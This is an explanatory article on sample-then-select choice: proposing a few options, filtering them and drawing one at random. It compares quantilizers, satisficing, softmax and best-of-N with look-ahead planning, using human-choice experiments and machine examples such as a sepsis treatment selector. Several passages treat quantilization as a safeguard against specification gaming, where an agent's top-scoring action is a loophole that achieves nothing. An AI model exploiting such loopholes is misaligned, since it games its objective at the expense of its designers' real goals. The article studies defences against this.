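# Choosing at random from a shortlist of good options: how sample-then-select decisions work and how they compare with planning

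## The procedure in three steps, with a worked example

A sample-then-select procedure is a way to decide when there are too many options to examine them all. The agent, a person or a computer program, generates a few options, discards the ones that look poor and acts on one of the rest, often picked at random. Psychologists use such models to explain how people choose what to eat. Computer scientists build the same steps into programs that write text or control robots, and some AI safety researchers have proposed the random pick as a safeguard for machines whose goals leave out something their designers care about.

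Classical theories of choice don't need this shortcut because they assume a perfectly rational agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this agent as having complete information about its options, foreseeing the consequences of each one, and being able to solve whatever optimization problem results. In his 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people do or could carry out such computations in choices of any complexity. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow roughly 10^24 legal continuations. When he looked for a good move instead of the best one, he needed to consider fewer than 100 continuations in each of the two positions he tried.

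Everyday choices can be just as unmanageable. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, imagine a psychology student called Sally who wants lunch. Hundreds of restaurants lie within a moderate walk and thousands within a short taxi ride, and she could also grow her own crops or steal from the communal refrigerator. She can't consider every option before she needs to eat. She thinks of Chipotle and Taco Bell, and goes to one of them.

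### Propose, filter, draw

The agent first draws N candidates from a *proposal distribution*, p, in which each option *a* has probability p(*a*) of being drawn. (Papers on quantilizers, one version of the procedure, call this the base distribution.) The distribution may be flat, so that every option is equally likely, or it may favour options that tend to be good across many situations. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, simulate both kinds. They also simulate drawing with replacement, in which case the same option can come up twice, and without it, because they note that there is little evidence on which of these people do.

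To filter the candidates, the agent next gives each one a *score*, s(a), which is its own estimate of how good the option is. The score can differ from the *true value*, v(a), which is how good the option really is by the standard that the decision ought to serve. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines an action's performance as the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent can compute, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't know. In the notation here, the implicit reward is v(a) − s(a).

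A filter can keep either the top fraction q of the proposal distribution, ranked by score (q = 0.1 keeps the best-scoring tenth), or every option that reaches a fixed bar. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a fixed bar. It explores until it has visited every state of its environment, lists the states whose observed reward reaches the bar, picks one uniformly at random, then goes there and stays. With a fixed bar, the shortlist is longer when good options are plentiful and may be empty when they are scarce.

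The options that pass the filter form the *shortlist*, and the agent makes a *final draw* from it. Every option on the shortlist may be equally likely to be drawn, or options with higher scores may be more likely.

Chance can therefore enter when options are proposed, when one is chosen, or at both steps. Under *best-of-N*, the agent draws N candidates and takes the one with the highest score, so only the proposals are random. For the wandering agent, only the final draw is random, because it has seen every state by the time it chooses. Phillips and colleagues propose a model of human choice in which chance affects both which options come to mind and which of those few the person picks. The LessWrong discussion *explained simply quantilizers* mentions a simple version with chance at both steps, in which the agent samples N actions and then picks at random from the top share of that sample.

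### Ten actions and one bad score

Suppose an agent has ten actions, all equally likely to come up as candidates, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Nine of the scores are right, but the action that scores 10 has a true value of 0, perhaps because it is a loophole that scores well and achieves nothing.

An agent that acts on the first thing it thinks of gets, on average, (1 + 2 + … + 9 + 0)/10 = 4.5. An agent that scores all ten actions and takes the top one always gets 0. If it keeps the top three and picks among them at random, it gets an average of (8 + 9 + 0)/3, or about 5.67.

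Best-of-2 draws two actions with replacement and picks the one with the higher score. Both score k or less with probability k²/100, so the higher score is exactly k with probability (k² − (k − 1)²)/100 = (2k − 1)/100. The action that scores 10 is picked 19% of the time but contributes nothing because its true value is 0. Multiplying the other true values, 1 to 9, by their probabilities and adding the results gives an expected value of 5.25.

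Now repair the bad score, so that the top action really is worth 10. The same sums give the right-hand column below.

| Rule | Expected true value, top score wrong | Expected true value, all scores right |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one random proposal | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Best-of-2, with replacement | 5.25 | 7.15 |
| Random pick from the top three | 5.67 | 9 |
| Always take the top score | 0 | 10 |

With a correct score, taking the top-scoring action goes from the worst method to the best. The final random draw then only reduces value, by one point on average in this example, because two times in three the agent picks an action it had ranked below the best one.

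The left-hand column, however, shows that the agent that picks from the top three chooses the worthless action one time in three, compared with 19 times in 100 under best-of-2 and one time in ten with a single random proposal. The rule with the best average is therefore also the most likely of the three chance-based rules to make this mistake. It still has the best average because its other two options are worth 8 and 9, and because a true value of 0 is a mild failure. Extending the shortlist to the top four or five actions would raise the average to 6, but keeping all ten would lower it to 4.5.

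*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses apples to illustrate why picking at random from good-enough options can be safe. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, an apple taken at random is very likely fine. The ten actions are a harder case because the set is small and the bad action is ranked highest.

The rule that picks at random from the top three is a *quantilizer* with q = 0.3. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer as choosing a random action from the top few percent of some distribution, ranked by expected utility, with a proven limit on how much worse than that distribution it can do. In Carey's formula, an action above the cut-off gets probability p(a)/q, an action below it gets zero, and the action that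 straddles it gets whatever probability remains. With q = 0.25 in the example, the actions scoring 10 and 9 each get 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, and the action scoring 8 gets the remaining 0.2, for an expected true value of 5.2. At q = 1 the quantilizer reproduces the proposal distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes an agent that always takes the top-scoring action.

### Five rules that resemble it

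*Maximizing* means taking the highest-scoring option of all those available. Best-of-N takes the highest-scoring option in a sample, so with a large enough N it comes close to maximizing over everything the agent might propose.

*Satisficing* is Simon's alternative, and it is the easiest of the five to confuse with a draw from a shortlist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, the agent looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches a preset *aspiration level*. Simon's example is a person selling a house who has decided that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller never makes a shortlist or draws from one, but the two methods can give the same results. If the agent in our example sets its aspiration level at 8 and the ten actions come up in random order, without repeats, then the first acceptable one is equally likely to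 be the 8, the 9 or the 10. That again gives 5.67, and the agent has to score only 2.75 actions on average. If the order is fixed, for example by habit, the agent ends up with the same action every time, which could be the worthless one. Simon recognized that the order matters, and wrote that nobody has a theory that predicts which alternative a chess player will examine first.

Under the *softmax rule*, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a *temperature*. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a temperature near zero makes the agent almost always choose the action with the top score. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* shows that at a temperature of 1, an action scoring two points below another is chosen about 14% as often. Softmax doesn't filter out any actions, so even the worst has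 a small chance of being chosen. In the example where the top-scoring action is actually worthless, softmax at temperature 1 picks it 63% of the time and averages about 3.1.

*Epsilon-greedy* choice takes the top-scoring action most of the time and a random action in a small fraction ε of cases. With ε = 0.1, it earns 0.45 when the top score is wrong and 9.55 when every score is right. The random choices help the agent learn, since it can't discover that it has misjudged a lower-ranked action without trying it. But they include good and hopeless actions alike, and *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* suggests that it may be more sensible to select among the good ones. That suggestion refers to softmax, though a final draw from a shortlist would address the same problem.

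*Look-ahead planning* means choosing an action by using a model of the world to predict its consequences over several steps. A chess player plans this way when considering how Black will answer a move and what White could do next.

### Planning as the scorer

Unlike the other four, planning is mainly a way of scoring options. It doesn't determine which options the agent considers or how the agent chooses once they are scored, so an agent can plan inside the procedure. Simon's chess player does this. White tentatively picks a move, explores Black's replies, and if one of them spoils the position, rejects the move and tries another.

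Phillips and colleagues build their model around this division of labour. Each option has a remembered *past value*, an easily recalled record of how good it has been on average. The agent draws a handful of options, without replacement, using a softmax over past values. It then calculates each option's current value through laborious planning and makes the final choice using a second softmax, this time over current values. Sally, for example, draws a few restaurants from memory, then uses planning to check them for walnuts, to which she is allergic.

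The simulation compared three kinds of agent, with 10,000 agents of each kind and 1,000 options per decision. One kind did no planning, one planned over all 1,000 options, and one planned over only ten options drawn from memory. When past and current values had a correlation of 0.75, the agent that planned over ten did almost twice as well as the one without planning and came close to the one that planned over everything. When the correlation was low, the agent that planned over ten and the one without planning both did poorly, since careful planning helps little if the options drawn from memory are the wrong ones.

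That comparison treats planning as demanding but doesn't count the time it takes. Morris, Phillips and colleagues count that time in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. Their agents have 1,025 units of time. Consulting memory takes none, planning takes 1 unit per option, and carrying out an action takes 25. An agent that plans over all 1,000 options can act only once, though it acts well. An agent that relies on memory alone can act 41 times, but less well. One that plans over ten options each time can act 29 times. In the cases they plot, the agent earned the most by planning over between 2 and 12 options whenever memory was an imperfect guide to the present situation. When memory was a perfect guide, planning was wasted effort. Planning over all the options was never best, however closely memory matched the present situation.

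Morris and colleagues found that planning over all possible actions became more reasonable when there were only 20, particularly when each took a long time to carry out, but it still did not outperform the mixed approach.

Machines can have the same arrangement. Carey points out that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch arrived at quantilization independently while working on model-based planning. They scored each policy by its expected performance in a learned model of the world, so planning produced the ranking and the quantilizer chose from it. Sampling can also take place inside planning, as in Monte Carlo planning, where the agent samples actions within the futures it simulates.

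Sample-then-select and planning can be combined, so the useful comparison is between amounts of planning, meaning how many options to plan over and how far ahead. Thinking time matters here because in Morris and colleagues' simulation, each unit spent on evaluation is unavailable for action. The accuracy of the scores also matters, whether they come from memory or from a plan, since one wrong score out of ten was enough to make taking the top option the worst rule instead of the best. The ten-action example doesn't show how many steps ahead matter, because its agent chooses once and receives the value immediately. In chess, most of a move's value lies in the position it leads to. For such cases, Simon suggested that the player look ahead to some planning horizon and add an estimate of how good the position would be there.

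## How options come to mind

An agent using a sample-then-select procedure can only score and choose options it has proposed, so its choice can be no better than the best of them. Planning has the same limit. A chess player who looks ahead still has to think of a move before examining it, and Sally can't choose a restaurant that never occurred to her, however well she plans.

This limit matters most when there are many options. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options, ten of them excellent, and time to examine ten candidates. If every option is equally likely to come up, the chance that at least one candidate is excellent is about 10%, and better scoring does not raise it. To improve its chances, the agent has to propose more candidates, which takes time, or better ones.

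### Remembered value and current value

In the model that Phillips and colleagues propose, memory supplies the better candidates, since options with a high past value are likelier to come up. The chance that option *i* is the first to come to mind is

Pr(*i* comes to mind) = exp(β₁ · past(*i*)) / Σⱼ exp(β₁ · past(*j*)),

where the sum runs over all the options. The number β₁ is an inverse temperature (1 divided by the temperature of a softmax rule). At zero, every option is equally likely to come up, and as it grows, the options with the best record crowd out the others. Once K options have come up, the person works out the current value of each and chooses with

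Pr(*i* is chosen) = exp(β₂ · current(*i*)) / Σⱼ exp(β₂ · current(*j*)).

This sum covers only the K candidates. Any other option has no chance at all, however good it would be today.

If each of the ten excellent options has a memory rating three points above that of the other 990, then with β₁ = 1 each is e³, or about 20, times as likely to come up first as an ordinary option. This raises the chance that ten draws without replacement include at least one excellent option from about 10% to about 84%.

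Phillips and colleagues point to a known shortcut for drawing K options without replacement in a single pass, which avoids recalculating the probabilities after every draw. The agent gives each option a random number from an exponential distribution, divides that number by the option's probability, and keeps the K options with the lowest results. The agent can process all the options in parallel.

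Their simulation of 1,000 options used five environments, with correlations between past and current value of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Values followed a lognormal distribution, so most options were bad and a few were very good. The agent that planned over every option did best in all five environments. When the correlation was zero, the ten candidates the mixed agent drew from memory were no better than ten options picked at random, and evaluating them carefully couldn't make up for that.

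To test whether any ten options would have done as well, Morris and colleagues added agents that planned over a randomly assembled set. Agents that proposed options by remembered value did much better at every correlation tested, from 0.25 to 1. The mixed agents used no randomness, since they took the K options with the highest past values and then chose the best of those. The benefit in that simulation therefore came from using memory to propose options, not from randomness.

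### Testing the model on people

Phillips and colleagues tested the model by teaching people the value of 14 common English nouns, such as "basket" and "machine". Half the words were worth 0 to 2 points and half were worth 8 to 10. Over 112 trials, people chose between a word and a fixed number of points. They then answered eight new questions under time pressure, such as which word had the most vertical lines in its letters, at 10 points per line. The researchers told people that the old points had no bearing on the new answers.

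After exclusions, 205 of the 300 participants remained. They did far better than chance on the new questions, but they also picked formerly valuable words more often than chance (p = 0.01). The researchers compared several models of how people answered, because people might have ignored some questions and relied on the old points instead. One model clearly outperformed the others. In that model, people assemble a set of two to four words and evaluate only those.

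The winning model differs from the two formulas in that what comes to mind depends on both past value and a rough guess at current value, perhaps based on a cue such as the word's length. Past value carried only 17% of the weight on average, and less than 10% for about half the participants. The experiment is better evidence that people evaluate a small set of options than that past value determines which options are in it, although the task gave participants good reason to disregard the old points.

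Forgetting is unlikely to explain the result. People recalled 10.7 of the 14 words on average, and the researchers fitted each person's choices using only the words that person recalled. There was also weak evidence that people hardly thought of low-value words as options. When they had to judge quickly whether it had been possible to choose a given word in the first stage, they tended to call low-value words impossible, but they didn't when they had more time.

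Morris and colleagues found a stronger effect of past value with more familiar options. Their nine experiments, with 3,972 people after exclusions, began with a question about dinner. People imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid foods that were moist, had seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a meal. Afterwards they listed everything that had come to mind, including ideas they had rejected at once, and rated each food.

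Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for how much the person liked them in general, but only 49% scored above it for how well they suited the restrictions. Of the foods people finally chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability. General liking predicted which foods came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did (standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16), but it had no significant effect on which of those foods people chose. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, about cooking for a friend on crutches. A third experiment tested whether foods come to mind just because people eat them often. Frequency had some effect (0.12), but liking had a larger one (0.34).

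People already have a lifetime of experience with meals, so the researchers next used values they had assigned themselves. They gave the twelve months random values from 1 to 12 points, trained people on them over 132 choices, and then asked for a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. In all three experiments of this kind, months worth more points in training were more likely to come to mind. The evidence from each was modest, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. After a month came to mind, its value in training had no detectable influence on whether the person chose it.

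Although better months generally came to mind more often, the very worst months came to mind a little more often than middling ones. The best months also had point values furthest from zero, so people might have been thinking of large numbers rather than good options. If so, people whose months lost points should have thought most often of the months that lost the most. In a larger experiment with 1,787 people, the months lost points instead of earning them for about half the participants. Better months still came to mind more often overall, but the effect was clear only among people whose months earned points.

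### When the past is a poor guide

Past value can be a misleading guide when circumstances change. In the example with 1,000 options, suppose the ten excellent ones have remembered values three points below the rest instead of three points above. The chance that ten draws include any of them drops to about 0.5%, roughly a twentieth of the chance with blind proposals.

People sometimes think of things they like even when they are looking for something they dislike. Morris and colleagues asked some participants which meal they would most want someone to cook for them, and others which they would least want. People looking for the worst meal were over six times more likely to think of a food they liked than people looking for the best meal were to think of one they disliked. This may be partly because people like more foods than they dislike. A version that asked about months instead of meals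 avoids that problem, and its results pointed in the same direction, but the researchers call them preliminary because only one of the two rounds of data gave a significant result.

They argue that past value is therefore more than another search term. A car buyer can search for cars above or below $20,000 with equal ease, but people can't easily search their memory for bad meals instead of good ones.

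Morris and colleagues reply to the objection that they designed these tasks to make memory useless. In most real decisions, what worked before is a reasonable guide, and their simulations show that even a weak correlation between an option's past and current value makes proposing what worked before better than proposing at random. People can also search memory by what the situation requires. Someone who needs a food that isn't chewy can think of soups directly, though nobody can search directly for months whose third letter is near Z. The objection is strongest when conditions change suddenly and people can't search memory by the new requirement.

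### Which actions to think about in advance

Past values can come from imagining actions as well as from taking them. People imagine what they might do or might have done, and they tend to imagine actions they already think are good. Icard, Cushman and Knobe used simulated agents in *On the instrumental value of hypothetical and counterfactual thought* to test whether this habit prepares an agent well for later choices. In their simulations, each action has some probability of success, and the agent improves its estimate of that probability by observing outcomes. Every fifth trial is a real choice, and on the others the agent imagines an action. The five agents differ only in which action they imagine.

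| Agent | Action it imagines |
|---|---|
| Softmax | Usually one it rates highly |
| Softmin | Usually one it rates poorly |
| Infomax | The one it expects to learn most from |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | The one with the best mix of a high rating and few observations |
| Random | Any, with equal probability |

The UCB agent adds a bonus, c√(2 ln L / L_A), to its rating of each action, where L is the total number of observations, L_A is the number for that action, and c scales the bonus. Rarely observed actions get a large bonus, which shrinks as the agent observes them more.

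When success probabilities were spread evenly and an agent could bring only one action to mind at the moment of choice, agents did better if they favoured good actions. Softmax beat Random, and UCB beat Infomax by a wide margin, whether there were 10, 25 or 100 actions. Infomax had the more accurate overall picture but did slightly worse than Random, because some of its effort went into telling bad actions apart, which doesn't help an agent choose the best one.

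The advantage shrank or disappeared when the actions were very unequal. In one environment with 25 actions, the average chance of success was below 10%, but at least one action typically had a chance above 80%. Softmax would find an action that was well above average, keep returning to it and miss a much better one. Infomax considered all 25 and eventually found the best. With 100 actions, this took too long, and Infomax did no better than Random. When nearly every action was good, it made little difference which ones the agent thought about.

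Icard and colleagues then let each agent bring several actions to mind, find out how good each was in the current situation, and take the best. With 25 actions whose average quality was evenly spread, favouring good actions still helped noticeably when agents could consider four at once, but all the agents did equally well when they could consider close to ten. When only a few actions were usually any good, seeking information still helped even when agents could consider 20 of the 25, and UCB, which also favours good actions, did not do significantly better than Infomax. Favouring what already looks good is therefore sensible when an agent can consider only a few of its options, as is usually the case for people. It is a poor way to find the one excellent option among many bad ones, a situation that Icard and colleagues suggest arises in some areas of science.

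### Taking the first option

With enough practice, a person's first idea may be good enough to act on. Johnson and Raab proposed a rule based on this idea in *Take The First* (2003) and tested it on handball players. In this type of task, players watch an attack unfold, imagine they have the ball, and name what they could do next. The handball players chose the first option they had named about 60% of the time. Their decisions were more often correct, and more consistent, when they had named one or two options than when they had named five or six.

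In *The power of simplicity*, Raab and Gigerenzer (2015) describe the rule as generating options in order of how well they have worked before, stopping after two or three, and choosing the first. The player makes no final random draw and doesn't need to score the options, because the order in which they come to mind already ranks them. Raab and Gigerenzer expect the rule to work when options differ widely in quality and the player has learned those differences from feedback, which a beginner has not yet done.

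An easy situation or greater skill could produce both a short list of options and a correct choice, so the handball result doesn't show that a player would decide better by thinking of fewer options.

### When bad options deserve attention

An agent that can choose any option gains little from studying the bad ones. In *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2024) looked for situations in which this changes. They showed people an incomplete block puzzle and six pieces. Larger pieces were worth more, but only if they fitted, and people had to rotate a piece in their heads to see whether it did.

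After five seconds, participants reported having thought about 2.66 pieces on average, and they favoured the large ones. Their response times were consistent with these reports. People then asked to pick the better of two large pieces took 2.56 seconds on average, while those asked to pick between two small ones took 5.20 seconds, presumably because they hadn't examined the small ones yet. When the researchers changed the rules so that small pieces were the valuable ones, people were quicker with the small pieces.

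The researchers next made one of the small pieces a "snake" that subtracted 10 points, and calculated what a rational agent should examine first. If the agent can choose among all six pieces, it should still start with the large ones, because once it has found the best piece it can ignore the rest. But if only two random pieces will be available at the end, and four of the six might be the snake, the agent should look for the snake first, because it may have no good piece to choose.

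People seemed to follow this advice. For some participants, every small piece was secretly a snake, so they found one immediately. For others, none of the small pieces was a snake, so the search never succeeded. The second group reported thinking about a larger share of the small pieces. In a follow-up experiment, people in that condition also took longer to choose between the two large pieces (2.89 seconds versus 2.11), which suggests the search had left them less time to examine the large pieces.

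This flexibility seems at odds with the finding that people kept thinking of nice meals when asked for nasty ones. The results probably differ because participants could see the six pieces and tell from their size which ones might be dangerous, so they only had to direct their attention, whereas meals have to be recalled from memory. Ongchoco and colleagues show that people can choose which visible options to examine, which is easier than choosing what will come to mind.

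### What makes the proposals in a machine

Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, use a neural network trained on earlier games to suggest promising moves, then simulate what would follow from them. In *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) built a small, similar planner to see whether it would overlook the same options that people do.

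Their game takes place in a train yard drawn as a grid. The player has five moves to push cargo onto targets, while a train advances one square at a time and destroys whatever it hits. Flipping a switch turns the train. After 60 practice rounds, people faced two new kinds of puzzle that required sacrificing less valuable cargo to save more valuable cargo. The solution was to switch the train towards the less valuable cargo in one kind, and to push that cargo into the train's path in the other.

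People solved 94.5% of the switching puzzles but only 62.5% of the pushing ones. In a second experiment, people with a seven-second limit solved 36.9% of the pushing puzzles, compared with 59.7% for people who had to wait seven seconds before moving. Those who failed seem not to have thought of the push, rather than to have thought of it and rejected it. Solving one pushing puzzle made people 12.8% more likely to solve later ones, but solving a switching puzzle didn't lead to a similar increase.

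The planner's network learned from 200,000 puzzles of the kinds used for practice and their best solutions. It estimated the value of each move, and the planner used those estimates to decide which moves to simulate first. The planner also did badly on the pushing puzzles when it ran few simulations, but it caught up when it ran more. When Zhang and colleagues removed the network's estimates, the planner no longer had particular trouble with pushing, but it lost the advantage that training had given it on the other kinds of puzzle. Unlike the planner's training, practice didn't make people worse at pushing.

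The planner failed because the network misjudged two moves in opposite directions. During practice, switching a train away from cargo had often saved the cargo without any loss, so the network overrated switching in the new puzzles. Pushing cargo in front of a train had only ever destroyed it, so the network underrated pushing. The planner tried the switch early and lowered its estimated value, but the switch was still the best move. It rarely tried the push, so it didn't correct that estimate. Scoring is therefore better at correcting overrated options than underrated ones, which may never be scored.

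Other artificial agents get their proposals from learned models. A robot can use a policy learned from demonstrations, which is a program that imitates how people acted in similar situations and gives each possible action a probability. A software agent can ask a language model for several possible actions, and the proposal distribution is then the model's probability of writing each one. Either source is likely to neglect actions that were rare in its training data, even when the situation calls for them. Drawing more samples helps, but slowly. If the right action has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each independent draw, the agent needs 693 draws to have an even chance of seeing it at least once.

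## How the filter works and how many samples are enough

An agent must make 693 proposals to have an even chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand action. It spends time on each proposal and still has to recognize that action among the rest. How much it gains depends on the filter and the number of proposals.

### Three filters as reweighting

The filters introduced earlier (a fixed threshold, a top fraction q and best-of-N) all multiply each option's probability by a weight that depends on its score. If the agent proposes option *a* with probability p(*a*) and chooses it with probability π(*a*), the weight is π(*a*)/p(*a*). A weight of 3 means the agent is three times as likely to choose the option as to propose it on any one draw.

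The weights are easiest to work out when scores vary continuously and never tie. An option's percentile, u, is the share of the proposal distribution that scores below it. A random proposal is equally likely to land at any percentile between 0 and 1, so the weight at u is the probability density of the chosen option's percentile.

For a draw from the top fraction q, Carey's formula gives options above the cut-off a weight of 1/q and all others a weight of zero. A fixed threshold works the same way, except that q is the share of proposals that reach the threshold. If half of them do, the weight is 2. If conditions worsen and only one in a thousand does, the weight rises to 1,000, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

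For best-of-N, the highest of N percentiles is below u only if all N are, which happens with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density N·u^(N−1), so the weight rises smoothly from zero for the worst option to N for the best.

The average percentile of the chosen option follows directly. For best-of-N it is

∫₀¹ u · N·u^(N−1) du = N/(N + 1),

and for a draw from the top fraction it is the midpoint between 1 − q and 1, or 1 − q/2. This average is also the chance that the chosen option outscores a fresh random proposal.

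### How far the choice moves from the proposals

Two measures summarize how much a filter changes the proposal distribution. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average logarithm of the weight, taken over the options the agent chooses. It is zero if the agent chooses exactly as it proposes. Every option chosen from the top fraction has the weight 1/q, so the divergence is log(1/q), using natural logarithms. For best-of-N it is

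∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N + (N − 1) · ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log u du = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because the last integral equals −1/N.

The *chi-squared divergence* is the squared difference between a proposal's weight and 1, averaged over the proposals. Squaring makes it more sensitive to a few very large weights. It equals 1/q − 1 for the top fraction q and (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) for best-of-N.

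| | Best-of-10 | Draw from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile | 0.909 | 0.95 |
| KL divergence | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 4.26 | 9 |
| Largest weight | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of choosing from the bottom 90% | 35% | 0% |
| Chance of choosing from the top 1% | 9.6% | 10% |

Drawing from the top tenth gives a better average than best-of-10 and departs further from the proposals. Nearly all of the difference comes from the lower end. Best-of-10 picks from the bottom 90% whenever all ten candidates fall there, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while the top-tenth filter never does. The two rules hardly differ at the upper end, so the filter's higher KL divergence doesn't mean that it favors extreme scores more strongly. Both rules make any option at most ten times as likely as it was among the proposals, and the safety argument for quantilizers depends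 on that limit.

Best-of-N reaches a higher mean percentile than a top-fraction filter with the same KL divergence, but a lower one than a filter with the same cap on the weights. A filter with the same KL divergence as best-of-10 would keep the top 25% and reach a mean percentile of only 0.877. A filter with the same mean percentile as best-of-10 would keep the top 18%, and its largest weight would be 5.5 instead of 10.

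Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far best-of-N moves a language model from its usual output, and many have treated the formula log N − (N − 1)/N as its exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large N is, the better output can at most double in probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.91 at N = 1,000.

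The formula fails there because the same output keeps coming up. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With ten samples and no output likelier than one in a million, the error is below 0.0002. Long texts usually meet that condition, but a short menu of actions does not.

For a short menu, Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability. Let F(*a*) be the chance that a random proposal scores no higher than option *a*, and F⁻(*a*) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two options tie, best-of-N chooses *a* with probability

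F(*a*)^N − F⁻(*a*)^N.

The best-of-2 probabilities in the earlier example with ten actions are a special case.

### Making a shortlist from a finite sample

A top-fraction filter refers to the whole proposal distribution, which an agent with too many options can't rank. It can instead draw N candidates, keep the k with the highest scores and choose one of those at random, with k/N equal to q. A candidate at percentile u reaches the shortlist if fewer than k of the other N − 1 candidates beat it, and then has one chance in k of being the final pick. Since there are N candidates, its weight is

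(N/k) · Pr(fewer than k of the other N − 1 candidates score higher).

A probability can't exceed 1, so the weight can't exceed N/k, which is 1/q. The sampled version therefore has exactly the same cap as the ideal one, even when the sample is small.

Setting k = 1 turns the formula into best-of-N, so best-of-10 is the crudest approximation to a draw from the top tenth. Keeping the best ten of 100 candidates instead raises the mean percentile from 0.909 to 0.946 and cuts the chance of landing outside the true top tenth from 35% to 12%. Keeping the best 100 of 1,000 cuts that chance to about 4%. Setting k = N gives every option a weight of 1, so an agent that draws many candidates and picks one at random without filtering has the same chance of choosing each option as if it had acted on its first proposal.

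If the agent already knows which score marks the top tenth, it can keep drawing proposals until one reaches that score. This is Simon's satisficing, with the score as the aspiration level. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) places satisficing among the strategies that suit a mind with limited time and computing power. The result is an exact draw from the top tenth, and it takes ten proposals on average, the same as best-of-10. But the number of proposals is hard to predict, and about one time in ten the agent needs more than 22.

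### When no candidate passes

An agent that draws a fixed number of candidates, N, may find that none of them passes the filter. If a share f of proposals would pass, the chance that all N candidates fail is (1 − f)^N. With ten candidates, that chance is 35% if one proposal in ten would pass, and 90% if one in a hundred would. When every candidate fails, the agent has to draw more, do nothing, or relax the filter.

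*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each has five dose levels, which makes 25 possible treatments. Every four hours, a language model trained on doctors' past decisions proposes eight treatments, possibly with repeats. A separate program called a critic makes two estimates of each treatment's long-term value. The filter removes treatments whose two estimates differ too much, and the system chooses the remaining treatment whose lower estimate is highest. If the filter would remove all eight, it removes none.

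The researchers calculate the exact probability of every treatment by applying the formula F^N − F⁻^N to a ranking that includes the filter. Any treatment that passes the filter ranks above any that fails, and within each group, treatments with higher values rank first.

Suppose the model proposes treatment A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. C has the highest estimated value, followed by B and then A, but C fails the filter, so the combined ranking from worst to best is C, A, B. With four candidates, the system chooses A with probability 0.7⁴ − 0.2⁴ = 0.24 and B with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. It chooses C only if all four candidates are C, which has probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. Without the filter, it would choose C 59% of the time. The filter therefore makes the system less likely to pick a doubtful treatment but can't guarantee that it never will.

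Pei and colleagues need exact probabilities because they test the system on old hospital records. To estimate how patients would have fared, they weight each recorded decision by how much more or less likely the system was than the doctors to make it. On 500 patients, with outcomes on a scale from −1 to 1, one of their two estimators gave the system a score of 0.58 with one proposal and 0.69 with either four or eight. The doctors' own decisions scored 0.57. Four proposals contained about three different treatments on average, and eight contained fewer than five, so the extra proposals were often repeats.

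Letting the critic choose freely among all 25 treatments gave a similar estimate, but on much weaker evidence. Its choices differed so much from what doctors had done that the researchers had to cap 92% of the weights, compared with about 48% under best-of-8. Even the best-of-8 result is uncertain, because few records closely match the system's choices. At a second hospital, the researchers couldn't distinguish best-of-8's advantage over the doctors from zero.

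### Why extra candidates add less and less

Going from N to N + 1 candidates raises the mean percentile by 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)). The second candidate adds 17 percentage points, while the eleventh adds less than one. Percentiles understate the benefit when the best options are far apart in value, so the table also shows the average best score for normally distributed scores.

| Candidates | Mean percentile | Mean best score, in standard deviations above average | KL divergence |
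|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 89% | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 97% | 2.07 | 2.50 |

Going from 16 candidates to 32 improves the best score by about half as much as going from one to two, and takes 16 times as many additional draws. Returns diminish more slowly if a few options are far better than the rest. If the share of options scoring above x falls in proportion to 1/x², quadrupling the number of candidates roughly doubles the best score. These gains are in the score, and when the score is wrong, the selected option's true value can stop rising much earlier, or fall.

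Returns also diminish faster when the candidates share a flaw. In *PlanDiv*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated robots that attempt chains of five tasks. They sampled candidate movements from three kinds of policy and acted on the one the policy rated most likely. Going from one candidate to four added 0.15 to 0.21 completed tasks per chain, but going from four to eight added only 0.06 or 0.07.

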